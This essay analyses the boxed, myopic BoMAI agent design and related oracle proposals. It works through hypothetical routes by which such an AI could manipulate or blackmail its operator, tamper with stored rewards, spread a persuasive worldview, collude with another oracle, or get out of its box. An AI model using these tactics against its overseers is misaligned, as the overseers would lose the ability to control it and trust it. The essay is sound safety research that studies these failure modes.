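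If the operator can cancel rewards that BoMAI has already earned, BoMAI has more to lose by attempting manipulation later in the episode. After step 10, an attempt raises its expected reward if $98(1-d) > 80$, or $d$ below about 0.18. After step 90, it does so only if $82(1-d) > 80$, or $d$ below about 0.024. A monitor who caught one attempt in ten ($d = 0.1$) would therefore deter late manipulation but not early manipulation.

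He would also have to recognise the manipulation. An operator under hypnosis might look strange, but one who is gradually forming a more favourable view of the machine just appears to be enjoying a good conversation.

Cohen was counting on people to change the setup and try again whenever one kind of manipulation got through. Dai objected that each new attempt could let through a different kind. If a few of the many possible kinds are catastrophic, a team that keeps patching and restarting runs the risk of catastrophe with every failure, rather than just once, as it would if it abandoned the design after the first. If 1% of the kinds were catastrophic and each failure were a random draw from them, the risk would be 1% after one failure and about 26% after thirty.

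Cohen doubted this, because BoMAI would manipulate the operator to get reward inside the room, and nothing would select its methods for causing a disaster outside. This suggests that the catastrophic share is far below 1%, but it doesn't address Dai's point that the risk accumulates with each retry. The retries probably wouldn't be random draws either, since each repair blocks the manipulation that somebody noticed, and whatever still works is likely to be harder to notice.

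### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it high reward. Since it doesn't care about what happens there, it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards.

They give two reasons why they don't think such threats are extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only by making the operator its agent, "knowingly or unknowingly", once he leaves. He could prevent the threatened outcome by doing nothing out there, so BoMAI could hardly make a credible threat. Second, they think an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible thing for it to threaten.

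The argument from doing nothing works well when the danger lies in something the operator can throw away. Suppose BoMAI tells him that the bridge design it gave him at step 12 has a fatal flaw, and offers to identify the flaw in return for full reward. He can throw the design away. He loses a day's work, but the flaw harms nobody because the bridge is never built.

It works much less well if the operator is an unknowing agent. If BoMAI claims to have planted an idea that he will act on or pass on without noticing, he doesn't know which actions to avoid. He can't simply do nothing, because he will go home, talk to people and report to whoever sent him in. He also has to judge the threat calmly after talking to BoMAI, which gains by frightening him.

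The operator also loses almost nothing by typing a 1, so he might give in even if he thought the threat had one chance in a thousand of being real. His best protection is the button that lets him leave. If he responds to any threat by leaving, BoMAI gets zeros. When honest work earns 0.8 per step, a threat raises BoMAI's expected reward only if he is more than 80% likely to give in, but that threshold falls to 20% on a task where honest work earns 0.2. BoMAI therefore has the strongest reason to threaten him when it is bad at the task, and an operator who reliably leaves removes that reason.

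BoMAI could threaten to tell the next operator something embarrassing that the current one had typed, and the current operator couldn't prevent that by doing nothing. But carrying it out in the next episode would earn BoMAI no reward, so an operator who understands its myopia has little reason to believe the threat.

### How persuasive are current AI systems?

In 2019 Cohen and Dai could only guess how hard it is to persuade someone through text on a screen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

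In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers. The debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which positions to argue and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people beyond the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

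| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

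The fourth experiment is closer to BoMAI's situation because the participants had something to give. After the conversation, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Unlike these participants, BoMAI's operator gives up no money when he gives reward.

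The results on accuracy weaken the hope that convincing answers will be correct. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and the participants were online survey takers, not experts evaluating work in their own field.

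Dai had suggested limiting the number of exchanges and the length of BoMAI's answers, and a result from Hackenburg and colleagues supports him. The AI systems in their study normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay. When the researchers held them to about 55 words and made them wait about 92 seconds, they did no better than elite debaters who had practised against the AI. But those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, and these limits also reduced participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. An operator who wants a research proposal would therefore give up some of what he came for.

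None of this measures how one operator would do in a closed room. Shifting people's views on a policy question by an average of 13 points is very different from getting an operator to type 1 for whatever appears on the screen. The operator would know what BoMAI is trying to maximise, could think for as long as the time limit allowed, and would presumably have training. On the other hand, the systems in the attitude experiments were following a general instruction to persuade by providing information, while BoMAI would choose every message for its predicted effect on this particular operator's rewards, using what it had learned from all earlier episodes. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but BoMAI only needs the operator to be convinced when he types the number.

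## Is the reward really final once the door opens?

BoMAI's safety argument assumes that the operator steps outside only when the episode's rewards are fixed. Cohen and colleagues first call those rewards "set in stone", then correct this to "set in silicon". Each reward is a number in a computer's memory that somebody could change later.

Suppose BoMAI tricks the operator into starting a process after he leaves the room, and this process eventually overwrites the episode's stored rewards with 1s. Whether BoMAI expects to gain from this depends on its world-model. In one possible world-model, the entry model, the reward is the number the operator types, at the moment he types it. In another, the record model, the reward is the number that ends up in the reward record. BoMAI's hypotheses include both.

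The record model gives BoMAI a reason to act on the outside world even if the walls are perfect and it cares only about the current episode. In the earlier invented example, honest work earns 80 over 100 timesteps. BoMAI could work honestly and use its last message to set the tampering in motion. If the tampering succeeds with probability $p$, all hundred stored rewards become 1, and the plan is worth

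$$80(1-p) + 100p = 80 + 20p$$

which is more than 80 for any $p$ above zero. BoMAI might even gain by driving the operator out after step 40, because the sixty zeros that follow are also just numbers in memory. That plan is worth $32 + 68p$, which beats honest work if $p$ is above about 0.71.

The designers' causal diagram has no path from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the same episode's rewards, but the record model has such a path. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't by themselves guarantee that the agent behaves nicely.

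### Why experience doesn't settle it

As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the number the operator typed and the number in the record are the same. The two models therefore make identical predictions about everything that happens, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights where it started:

$$\frac{w(\nu_{\text{record}} \mid h)}{w(\nu_{\text{entry}} \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_{\text{record}})}{w(\nu_{\text{entry}})}$$

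A million uneventful episodes wouldn't change this, because the models disagree only off-policy, about what would happen if BoMAI did something that led to tampering. If the record model started with more weight, BoMAI could plan with it and still have predicted every past observation correctly.

Learning the door rule does little to eliminate the record model, because that model also predicts the zeros that follow an early exit. The only difference is that, under the record model, somebody could change those zeros afterwards.

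Better hardware wouldn't be enough either. If the designers made the memory impossible to rewrite, the plan would fail, but only after the operator had gone out and started it. Deliberately altering a few stored rewards as a test would make things worse, because BoMAI learns from its stored history, which would then contain altered numbers that the record model predicts and the entry model doesn't.

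For the same reason, the safety proof's assumption that nobody has tampered with the computer matters more than usual. Cohen and colleagues remark that all results in computer science assume this. For most algorithms the assumption is a formality, but an intruder who changed some of BoMAI's rewards would also give it evidence for the record model.

Since experience can't separate the two models, the designers have to make sure the entry model starts with more weight. Cohen and colleagues have tried two ways of doing this.

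### An operator who might forget

The May 2019 preprint used a prior that favoured fast world-models. It also used an antechamber where the departing operator might be given amnesia, depending on a random draw at the end of each episode. If he forgot the episode, its events could not affect the outside world through him.

This was meant to slow the record model down. To predict a reward during the episode, the record model has to compute what will later happen to the stored number, which depends on whether the operator remembers what BoMAI told him. The draw hasn't happened yet, so the model has to assume an outcome. If it simulates him going home remembering BoMAI's instructions, and he then forgets them, it has to go back and simulate a different future. The entry model can wait for the draw before it computes anything outside the room.

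Let $f$ be the probability that he forgets. Let $c_1$ be the number of computation steps the record model wastes by wrongly guessing that he will remember, and $c_2$ the number it wastes by wrongly guessing that he will forget. However it guesses, its average loss per episode is at least

$$\min\{c_1 f,\ c_2(1-f)\}$$

If the coin is fair and either mistake wastes a thousand steps, the record model falls behind by an average of 500 steps per episode, or about half a billion steps after a million episodes. Each world-model has a limited computing budget, so a record model either needs a larger budget, which lowers its prior weight, or eventually runs out of steps and halts.

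Cohen and colleagues had to assume that every wrong guess wastes at least some minimum amount of computation. They also needed the No Grue Assumption, named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue after it. This assumption was meant to rule out models that follow one rule for familiar actions and a different rule for untried ones. To decide whether two rules were different, they asked in the preprint whether the same short English sentence could describe both, and in a footnote they addressed any reader "alarmed at the vagueness" of this test.

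In a note added to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen called the prior that replaced this one "much better". The new prior made both assumptions unnecessary, and with it BoMAI no longer depended on a way to erase a person's memory of a single episode.

### Penalising memory

The new prior penalises the memory that a world-model uses during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has a short work tape with $\ell$ cells and another tape of unlimited length. During an episode the machine can't move along the unlimited tape, so it must compute on the short one. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape without restriction, but it can't output observations or rewards.

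During the episode, the entry model only has to keep track of the room. After the operator leaves, it can use the unlimited tape to work out what happens outside before the next episode. The record model has to output each reward during the episode, but in that model the reward depends on what happens outside afterwards, so it has to fit a simulation of the aftermath onto the short tape. The prior therefore favours models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. An agent that plans with such a model expects to gain nothing by changing the outside world.

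In the 2020 version, the prior weight of a world-model falls by a factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for every cell of the short tape:

$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}$$

The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the record model needs 20 more cells than the entry model, its prior weight is lower by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, other things being equal. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

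The penalty also falls on accurate models. Suppose a crude model of the operator needs 1,000 fewer cells than the true one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the true model needs 1,000 bits of evidence to catch up, where each bit doubles its weight relative to the crude model. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the record model's handicap from a million to about a trillion, but the true model then needs 2,000 bits. A harsher penalty therefore makes BoMAI slower to learn. It also loosens the earlier bound on exploration, which has the prior weight of the true world in its denominator, so BoMAI might need the mentor for longer.

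### Benign world-models and the theorem

BoMAI's world-models are black boxes. One of them may output a reward of 0.8 without containing anything a programmer could recognise as an operator or a memory chip. Cohen and colleagues therefore define "benign" by comparing a model's outputs with real-world quantities, such as the number the operator has typed since BoMAI's last action.

A world-model *models* such a quantity if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same probability distribution as that quantity would have if BoMAI really took those actions. The world-model is *benign* if it models a quantity that does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause.

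The words "for every possible sequence of actions" matter because they cover actions that BoMAI never takes, and the entry and record models differ only on those. Of the two, only the entry model is benign. A model whose predictions about untried actions match nothing recognisable in the world isn't benign either. But a benign model can correctly predict that hypnotising the operator would raise the reward, because the hypnosis would happen inside the room.

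The safety proof depends on the **Space Requirements Assumption**, which says that any non-benign world-model that is sufficiently accurate on-policy uses more memory during an episode than the true world-model $\mu$. "Sufficiently accurate" means that, under BoMAI's policy, the model's probabilities for the whole future are within some small $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The intuition is that modeling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modeling the room alone.

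The assumption also implies that $\mu$ itself is benign, since $\mu$ is perfectly accurate and can't use more memory than itself. It therefore requires the true reward to be the one the operator enters, as the causal diagram shows.

From this, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode onwards, every } \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1$$

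Here $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the model BoMAI plans with in episode $i$. If the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, some penalty is harsh enough that, with at least 99% probability, BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models. Its models become accurate on-policy, and a harsh penalty probably rules out models larger than $\mu$. By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign is larger than $\mu$, so only benign ones remain.

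The theorem doesn't establish how small $\beta$ has to be or when the safe period begins. The 2019 preprint made a stronger claim, that BoMAI would become safe with probability 1 once the penalty was harsh enough, but this relied on assumptions that were much harder to define precisely.

### Would trial and error be enough?

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano argued that a theorem about the long run didn't need the amnesia machinery. When BoMAI acts on a mistaken incentive to corrupt its memory, the record model and the intended model make different predictions, and the record model loses weight when its prediction fails. So BoMAI can make this mistake only a finite number of times, and it is safe after the last one.

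Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't require dangerous behaviour in the meantime. I think this is the right standard, because Christiano's argument allows BoMAI to learn that tampering doesn't work by getting people to attempt it, and a single attempt could do irreversible damage in the outside world. With a suitable prior, BoMAI rejects the record model without testing it.

But the theorem still allows for an unsafe period at the start, and Cohen considered covering it by letting the mentor choose the actions in the first $E$ episodes. In the 2019 design, BoMAI was provably safe only after the prior had ruled out the record models and BoMAI's chosen model had become accurate enough on-policy. A large $E$ could cover the time needed to rule out the record models, but not the time needed for BoMAI's model to become accurate enough, because raising $E$ also delayed that.

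That would leave a period in which BoMAI could be dangerous only by being confused, a danger Cohen compared to that of a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a plausible world-model that would be dangerous then, but he didn't put much weight on that because it had taken him months to notice the record model.

Christiano wasn't convinced that ruling out record models would be enough, because many other things resemble memory and could cause similar trouble. Cohen answered that his proof also dealt with other kinds of bad model without trial and error. The Space Requirements Assumption now covers every accurate model that isn't benign, whatever the reward is in that model. This is simpler, but it makes Christiano's worry a reason to doubt the assumption.

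### Does modelling the outside world take more memory?

David Krueger won a $20 prize from Cohen's forum contest for a comment that the prize list describes as "Reusing simulation of human thoughts for simulation of future events". The problem is serious. To predict what the operator will type, a world-model has to predict his thinking, and he may well be thinking about life outside the room. If BoMAI shows him a design for a bridge, he might imagine how a crew would build it, who would have to approve it and what could go wrong. Even the entry model may need to simulate some of the outside world to predict his score, and the record model could reuse that simulation to predict what happens after he leaves.

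In the 2019 preprint, Cohen and colleagues argue that simulating events that never happen won't be "deeply and perfectly relevant" to the events that do, so it wastes some computing time. They accept that a clever record model might avoid part of the rewinding, but assume that some overhead remains.

The argument is weaker for memory, because a model can erase and reuse memory cells but can't recover the steps it has used simulating the wrong future. A record model could predict the operator's reply, clear its workspace and then simulate the aftermath in the same cells. It would still have to store the current state of the room while it did this. But the prior's penalty depends on the length of the tape, not the amount of work done on it, so the extra penalty might be small.

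The operator's daydreams are also much less detailed than the real outside world, which favours the assumption. A record model that has to simulate the real world in any detail will need far more space than he needs to imagine it. But the record model only has to be accurate on-policy, where nobody tampers with the record. A crude simulation of the outside world would be enough for that, even if its predictions about tampering were badly wrong.

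Another difficulty is that a rival model only has to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, while the true model $\mu$ predicts the room perfectly. A rival could save 30 cells by leaving out some habit of the operator's that almost never affects what he types, then use 20 of them to model the outside world. It would then be smaller than $\mu$ but not benign. Under the assumption, this is impossible when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove the assumption.

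The evidence is a comparison of ten OpenAI Gym environments, based on the leaderboard as of 3 September 2019. In the table, state dimension is the number of values that describe an environment's state, and network width is the width of the widest hidden layer.

| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
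| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker Hardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9. But the two Bipedal Walker environments have the same state dimension, and the network for the hardcore version is four times as wide, so something other than state dimension must also affect the width. The leaderboard also rewarded good scores rather than small networks, so a programmer who chose a width of 64 hadn't necessarily shown that 32 would fail.

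More importantly, the table compares different environments, while the assumption is about one environment inside another. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether a model needs more memory when its environment contains everything in a smaller one plus something extra. They had found no data on that. The test would address the reuse problem only if the smaller environment contained someone who thought about the larger one.

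### Grading after the operator leaves

In Cohen's earlier oracle idea, the operator makes a prediction before leaving and someone scores it later. This drops the rule that rewards come before the door opens, so the reward depends on the outside world. BoMAI could persuade the operator to predict that a drug trial will fail, and would get a perfect score if the operator then left and sabotaged the trial.

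The models that predict the trial's result would have no access to BoMAI's answer, so BoMAI would expect no benefit from sabotage, even though sabotage would work.

The designers can't protect BoMAI's ordinary reward in this way. The operator's score is supposed to depend on what BoMAI writes, so any model that predicts the score needs access to the text. A model with that access can also use the text to predict what the operator will do outside, so the main design needs a prior that penalizes models that make such predictions.

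Cohen and colleagues worked out the oracle idea further in the forecasting variant of 2021. There, a log later shows whether the event to which the operator gave probability $c$ happened. BoMAI predicts the log as a sequence that its own actions can't influence, and it tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\begin{cases} \log c & \text{if the event happens} \\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

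With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. An agent that understood its influence could persuade the operator to raise the forecast to 0.99 and then bring the event about, which would score about −0.01. BoMAI wouldn't plan this, because in its model the event is equally likely whatever it says.

That model is wrong whenever the operator acts on what he has learned. If BoMAI correctly warns him that a bridge is about to collapse, he might enter 0.95 as the probability of collapse, leave the room and get engineers to repair it in time. The log would record that the bridge stood, and the forecast would score about −3.00. BoMAI could not have predicted that its warning would save the bridge.

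## What effects does the operator carry out of the room?

The operator leaves the room with a warning, a research proposal or a changed belief, and he acts on it. If he gets a bridge repaired because of BoMAI's warning, he is using the agent as its designers hope. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that nobody could rule out side effects of what happens in the box, because those effects are the only reason the box is useful. BoMAI's answers will therefore change the outside world, perhaps a great deal. The safety argument implies only that BoMAI doesn't choose its answers for that purpose.

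### Intended, accompanying and arbitrary effects

Suppose an operator asks BoMAI for a compound that kills a crop fungus. BoMAI writes whatever will get him to enter high rewards, so his good opinion of the compound is an *intended* effect. He still holds that opinion after he leaves the room, but it can no longer increase BoMAI's reward for that episode. If the safety argument holds, BoMAI intends no effects outside the room.

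Other effects are side effects of whatever earns the reward. If the strongest compound impresses the operator most, BoMAI will recommend it, and it may also kill the earthworms. BoMAI would have chosen the compound for its strength, but the harm to the worms would be the same as if it had meant to kill them.

An effect is *arbitrary* when the reward doesn't determine which answer BoMAI gives. Suppose BoMAI could recommend either of two compounds, and each answer would earn a reward of 1 at all 100 timesteps, for a total of 100. One compound breaks down in the soil within a week, while the other poisons the groundwater for decades, which the operator can't detect. Cohen and colleagues let the algorithm break such ties arbitrarily, so it might choose the answer that comes first alphabetically.

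Exact ties between long answers are probably rare, because a detailed world-model will predict slightly different rewards for almost any two wordings. A trivial difference in predicted reward then determines which answer BoMAI gives. If the poisonous compound has a more memorable name, and the model predicts a total reward of 99.7001 for it and 99.7000 for the other, BoMAI recommends the poisonous one, regardless of how many people drink the contaminated groundwater.

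Under the door rule, once the operator presses the button, every remaining reward in the episode is 0 whatever BoMAI writes, so all possible texts are exactly tied. The designers could deal with this by blanking the screen as soon as he presses it.

Cohen and colleagues open their paper by warning that something smarter than us and indifferent to our concerns would threaten our existence, "just as we threaten many species despite no ill will". BoMAI is also indifferent to the outside world. But people who wipe out a species usually want its land or its meat, and BoMAI has no use for anything outside the room. This removes the most common reason for an indifferent agent to do harm, but it doesn't give BoMAI a reason to avoid harm.

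*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the difference with a toy example in which an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes him into the river and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues change the objective so that the agent ignores any gain that comes from moving him, and it then takes the long route. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, and its objective gives it no reason to pull him out.

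They argue that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the thing it might damage is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They contrast this with a program that makes you type a phrase before it deletes your files, which prevents accidents but not sabotage. Removing an agent's incentive guards against sabotage, so accidents need a separate defence.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated a content recommender that earned reward for clicks, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Removing the recommender's incentive to change what users liked slowed the drift in their preferences but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, so the drift was a side effect of doing the job well.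 Because the simulation assumed from the start that people come to like what they see, it shows that such effects are possible but not how common they are.

If BoMAI chooses arbitrarily among answers that would please the operator, it is unlikely to cause an elaborate disaster. A working recipe for a plague has to be right in hundreds of details, and very few of the answers that would please an operator asking about crop fungus contain one. An answer could much more easily leave out a warning. If the operator doesn't know that groundwater is an issue, an answer that never mentions it may please him just as much as one that does, or slightly more.

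### A worldview that spreads

Wei Dai's main worry was a side effect. If BoMAI has persuaded the operator of a worldview that makes him generous with reward, he may want to share that worldview when he leaves the room. This would earn BoMAI no reward, but Dai pointed out that the worldview could still turn out to be a "virulent memetic virus" that spreads from person to person. Cohen awarded this comment $40, listing it as "a plausible dangerous side-effect".

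Cohen agreed that BoMAI might select for an operator who was in some sense devoted to it. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world or cause an extinction, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach the operator how. Dai replied that he was instead afraid of bad but extremely persuasive ideas that would drastically limit what humanity could become. He thought a good long-term future may require whoever ends up in control of the universe to have solved a number of moral and philosophical problems correctly. If the wrong ideas spread widely enough, that may never happen, even if nobody dies.

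Cohen replied that, in general, surprising things don't happen by default unless something optimises for them. He compared BoMAI to the first nuclear reaction, which produced temperatures the atmosphere had never known. He thought it was right to ask what an unprecedented state of mind in the operator might lead to, just as people had been right to ask whether the reaction would set the air on fire. Dai said his concern was more specific.

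Cohen then restated the feared event as a virulent idea leaving enough powerful people stuck with absurd values that the future isn't even satisfactory. Both men accepted that a superintelligence could probably cause this if it tried, so they disagreed only about how likely it was to happen by accident. Cohen suggested looking for evidence in history. He didn't think Christianity was an example, because it neither spread virulently enough nor did enough to rule out a satisfactory future.

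Cohen's rule that surprising outcomes are unlikely unless the AI aims at them also counts against BoMAI's benefits. A cure for cancer would be very surprising, and BoMAI wouldn't be aiming at one. Cohen still expects technological progress, because it goes along with satisfying the operator. So the lack of an aim doesn't by itself make an outcome unlikely, and it also matters whether the outcome goes along with reward. Dai has a plausible candidate, since a belief strong enough to make someone give full marks for everything could easily be one that he wants to tell his friends about.

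Dai would still have to show that the idea keeps going once it is outside. BoMAI would tailor it to one operator over a long conversation, and his friends would get it second-hand, from him. Suppose each convert goes on to convince $R$ other people on average. If $R$ is below 1, the expected number of converts, counting the operator, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

which is 2 people for $R = 0.5$ and 10 for $R = 0.9$. Only if $R$ is above 1 can the idea keep growing until it runs out of people. BoMAI optimises the first conversion and is indifferent to $R$. Dai would need evidence that the ideas that work best on an operator also tend to have a high $R$, and that their effects last.

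Cohen would have to show that human beliefs are stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. They suggest that political beliefs might be, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. They also note that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it. So far, people have had to withstand only human persuaders and fairly weak machines. How stable their beliefs must be also depends on how much people use BoMAI. If one episode in a million released a disastrous idea, a thousand copies running ten episodes a day would have about a 63% chance of releasing one within 100 days.

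### Convincing but wrong

Paul Christiano questioned how useful BoMAI would be, because it produces "answers that look good to a human", which may not be good answers. He imagined relying on it in a complicated world where other people had less restricted AI advisers "helping them do crazy stuff", and expected to be left behind quickly. On this view, faulty advice is dangerous partly because it leaves careful people weak.

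Cohen's answer relied on repeated visits to the room. He would send in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal, which she would then test in the laboratory. The proposal might be worthless, but she would return knowing more about what doesn't work, and Cohen thought a correct idea would probably turn up after enough visits. The published protocol adds the step of asking BoMAI, in a later episode, for the best argument against its own proposal. Because BoMAI is myopic, the reward for the earlier proposal no longer counts by then, so it gains nothing by defending that proposal for its own sake.

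Better evaluators can greatly increase the share of accepted proposals that are correct. Suppose that one in a hundred plausible proposals is correct, and that the evaluators accept all the correct ones and a tenth of the faulty ones. About 9% of the proposals they accept are then correct. If they learn from experience to accept only 1% of the faulty ones, this share rises to about 50%, and at 0.1% it is about 91%.

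That calculation is too favorable to the protocol because it treats proposals as random draws, whereas BoMAI searches for the one with the highest expected reward. If the correct proposal would get 0.9 and a single faulty one would get 0.95, BoMAI offers the faulty one, even if the evaluators would see through every other faulty proposal. Each failure in the laboratory may eliminate only one faulty proposal that would outscore the correct one. The protocol works if there are few such proposals, or if one lesson eliminates many of them. Cohen and Dai disagreed about whether people learn in this way.

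*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which chess players get advice from AI systems that are far better at chess than they are and that may be trying to sabotage them. Players soon find out from the game whether the advice was good, so researchers could measure whether they get better at spotting bad advice. Research proposals would be a harder test because their results take years.

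Cohen and colleagues recommend this kind of tinkering only because they consider deception "not a dangerous failure mode". But the danger of a wrong answer depends on the question as well as on BoMAI's motives. A useless cancer drug that fails in a dish wastes a few months. A faulty bridge design may kill people before anyone finds the mistake, though engineers can build a model first.

A much worse case is Cohen's plan to ask BoMAI how to make a safe *unbounded* AGI, presumably one without BoMAI's restrictions, and in the next episode ask why the proposal would fail. If the proposal is convincing but wrong, the decisive test is to build the AGI, and there may be no second attempt. The evaluators would have to rely largely on arguments for and against the proposal, all of which BoMAI would have chosen for how convincing they sound. The claim that people can safely correct BoMAI's errors by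 trial therefore holds only where a contained test would expose the error.

Better evaluation also doesn't help when the advice is correct and the harm comes from using it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI whose advice gives an apparent defender enough information to sabotage the attacker, so that the two swap roles. An operator who asks how to protect his country's power grid may leave the room knowing how to shut down another country's.

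### Armstrong's oracles

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its goals conflict with its users' goals, because its answers still reach people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would make the answers safe to read. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

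Their *counterfactual oracle* gets reward only for answers that nobody reads. Each time it answers, there is a small probability of an erasure, $E$. If the erasure happens, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. If $F$ is the quantity people want to know and $o$ is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is

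$$R = I_E \cdot \big[-(F-o)^2\big]$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle does best by answering $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the answer. An answer that talked people into releasing it would gain nothing, because it would have its effect only when the reward was already 0.

BoMAI's reward also comes before its answer can affect the outside world, but its operator reads the answer before he gives the reward, so BoMAI can gain by influencing his thinking. The counterfactual oracle can't gain this way, which would remove the selection for generous worldviews that troubled Dai. The oracle's design also leaves much less to arbitrary choice, because exactly one number earns the most reward, whereas many different texts might please an operator equally.

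The drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a simulation where predictions influence investors and customers. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 with no prediction made $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$ when people read a prediction of 6. To be correct when people read its prediction, the network would have had to predict 10.5, since $4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5$, and that prediction would have been true only because the network made it. The network's error went to zero for erased answers but not for the answers that people read.

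This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because we act on them. A counterfactual oracle can predict that a bridge will collapse if nobody hears the warning, and it loses no reward when engineers repair the bridge. The paper also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer.

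A counterfactual oracle can't do much of the work that the designers want from BoMAI, because somebody has to be able to score its answers without reading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Erasing an original research proposal would remove any chance of trying it. Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs a hundred questions on average to get feedback once.

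Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, has to choose its answer from a list that people have checked beforehand. In the extreme case, it can only say yes or no. It is rewarded after people act on its answer and see the results, so it can have an incentive to influence the outside world. For example, if it has to name the share that will rise most this week, it may gain by naming one that investors will rush to buy because of its answer. The oracle is safe only because no answer on the list would do serious harm. BoMAI can give almost any answer, but its reward doesn't depend on what happens outside.

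A low-bandwidth oracle could still help with research. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving it a list of projects, funding the one it picks and another chosen at random, and rewarding it according to how much better its pick turns out than the random one. People supply the projects, so the operator takes only a choice out of the room. If the list has 1,024 projects, that choice carries 10 bits. A 1,000-character text drawn from 27 symbols can carry about 4,755 bits, and nobody could check every possible text in advance.

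Even short answers can be dangerous when combined. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, the oracles could each supply half of a harmful message and share the benefit of escaping. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that people settle each oracle's reward before asking the next question. BoMAI's episodes meet that requirement, but a single BoMAI answer is long enough to contain the whole harmful message.

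## Could anything pass through the walls before the episode ends?

The episode's rewards are already fixed when the operator carries BoMAI's answer out through the open door. A message that got through a wall while the door was shut would be more serious, because some rewards would still be to come. The safety argument depends on a room that prevents this, and Cohen and colleagues propose a design in an appendix. They call it elaborate but think a nation or a large company could afford it.

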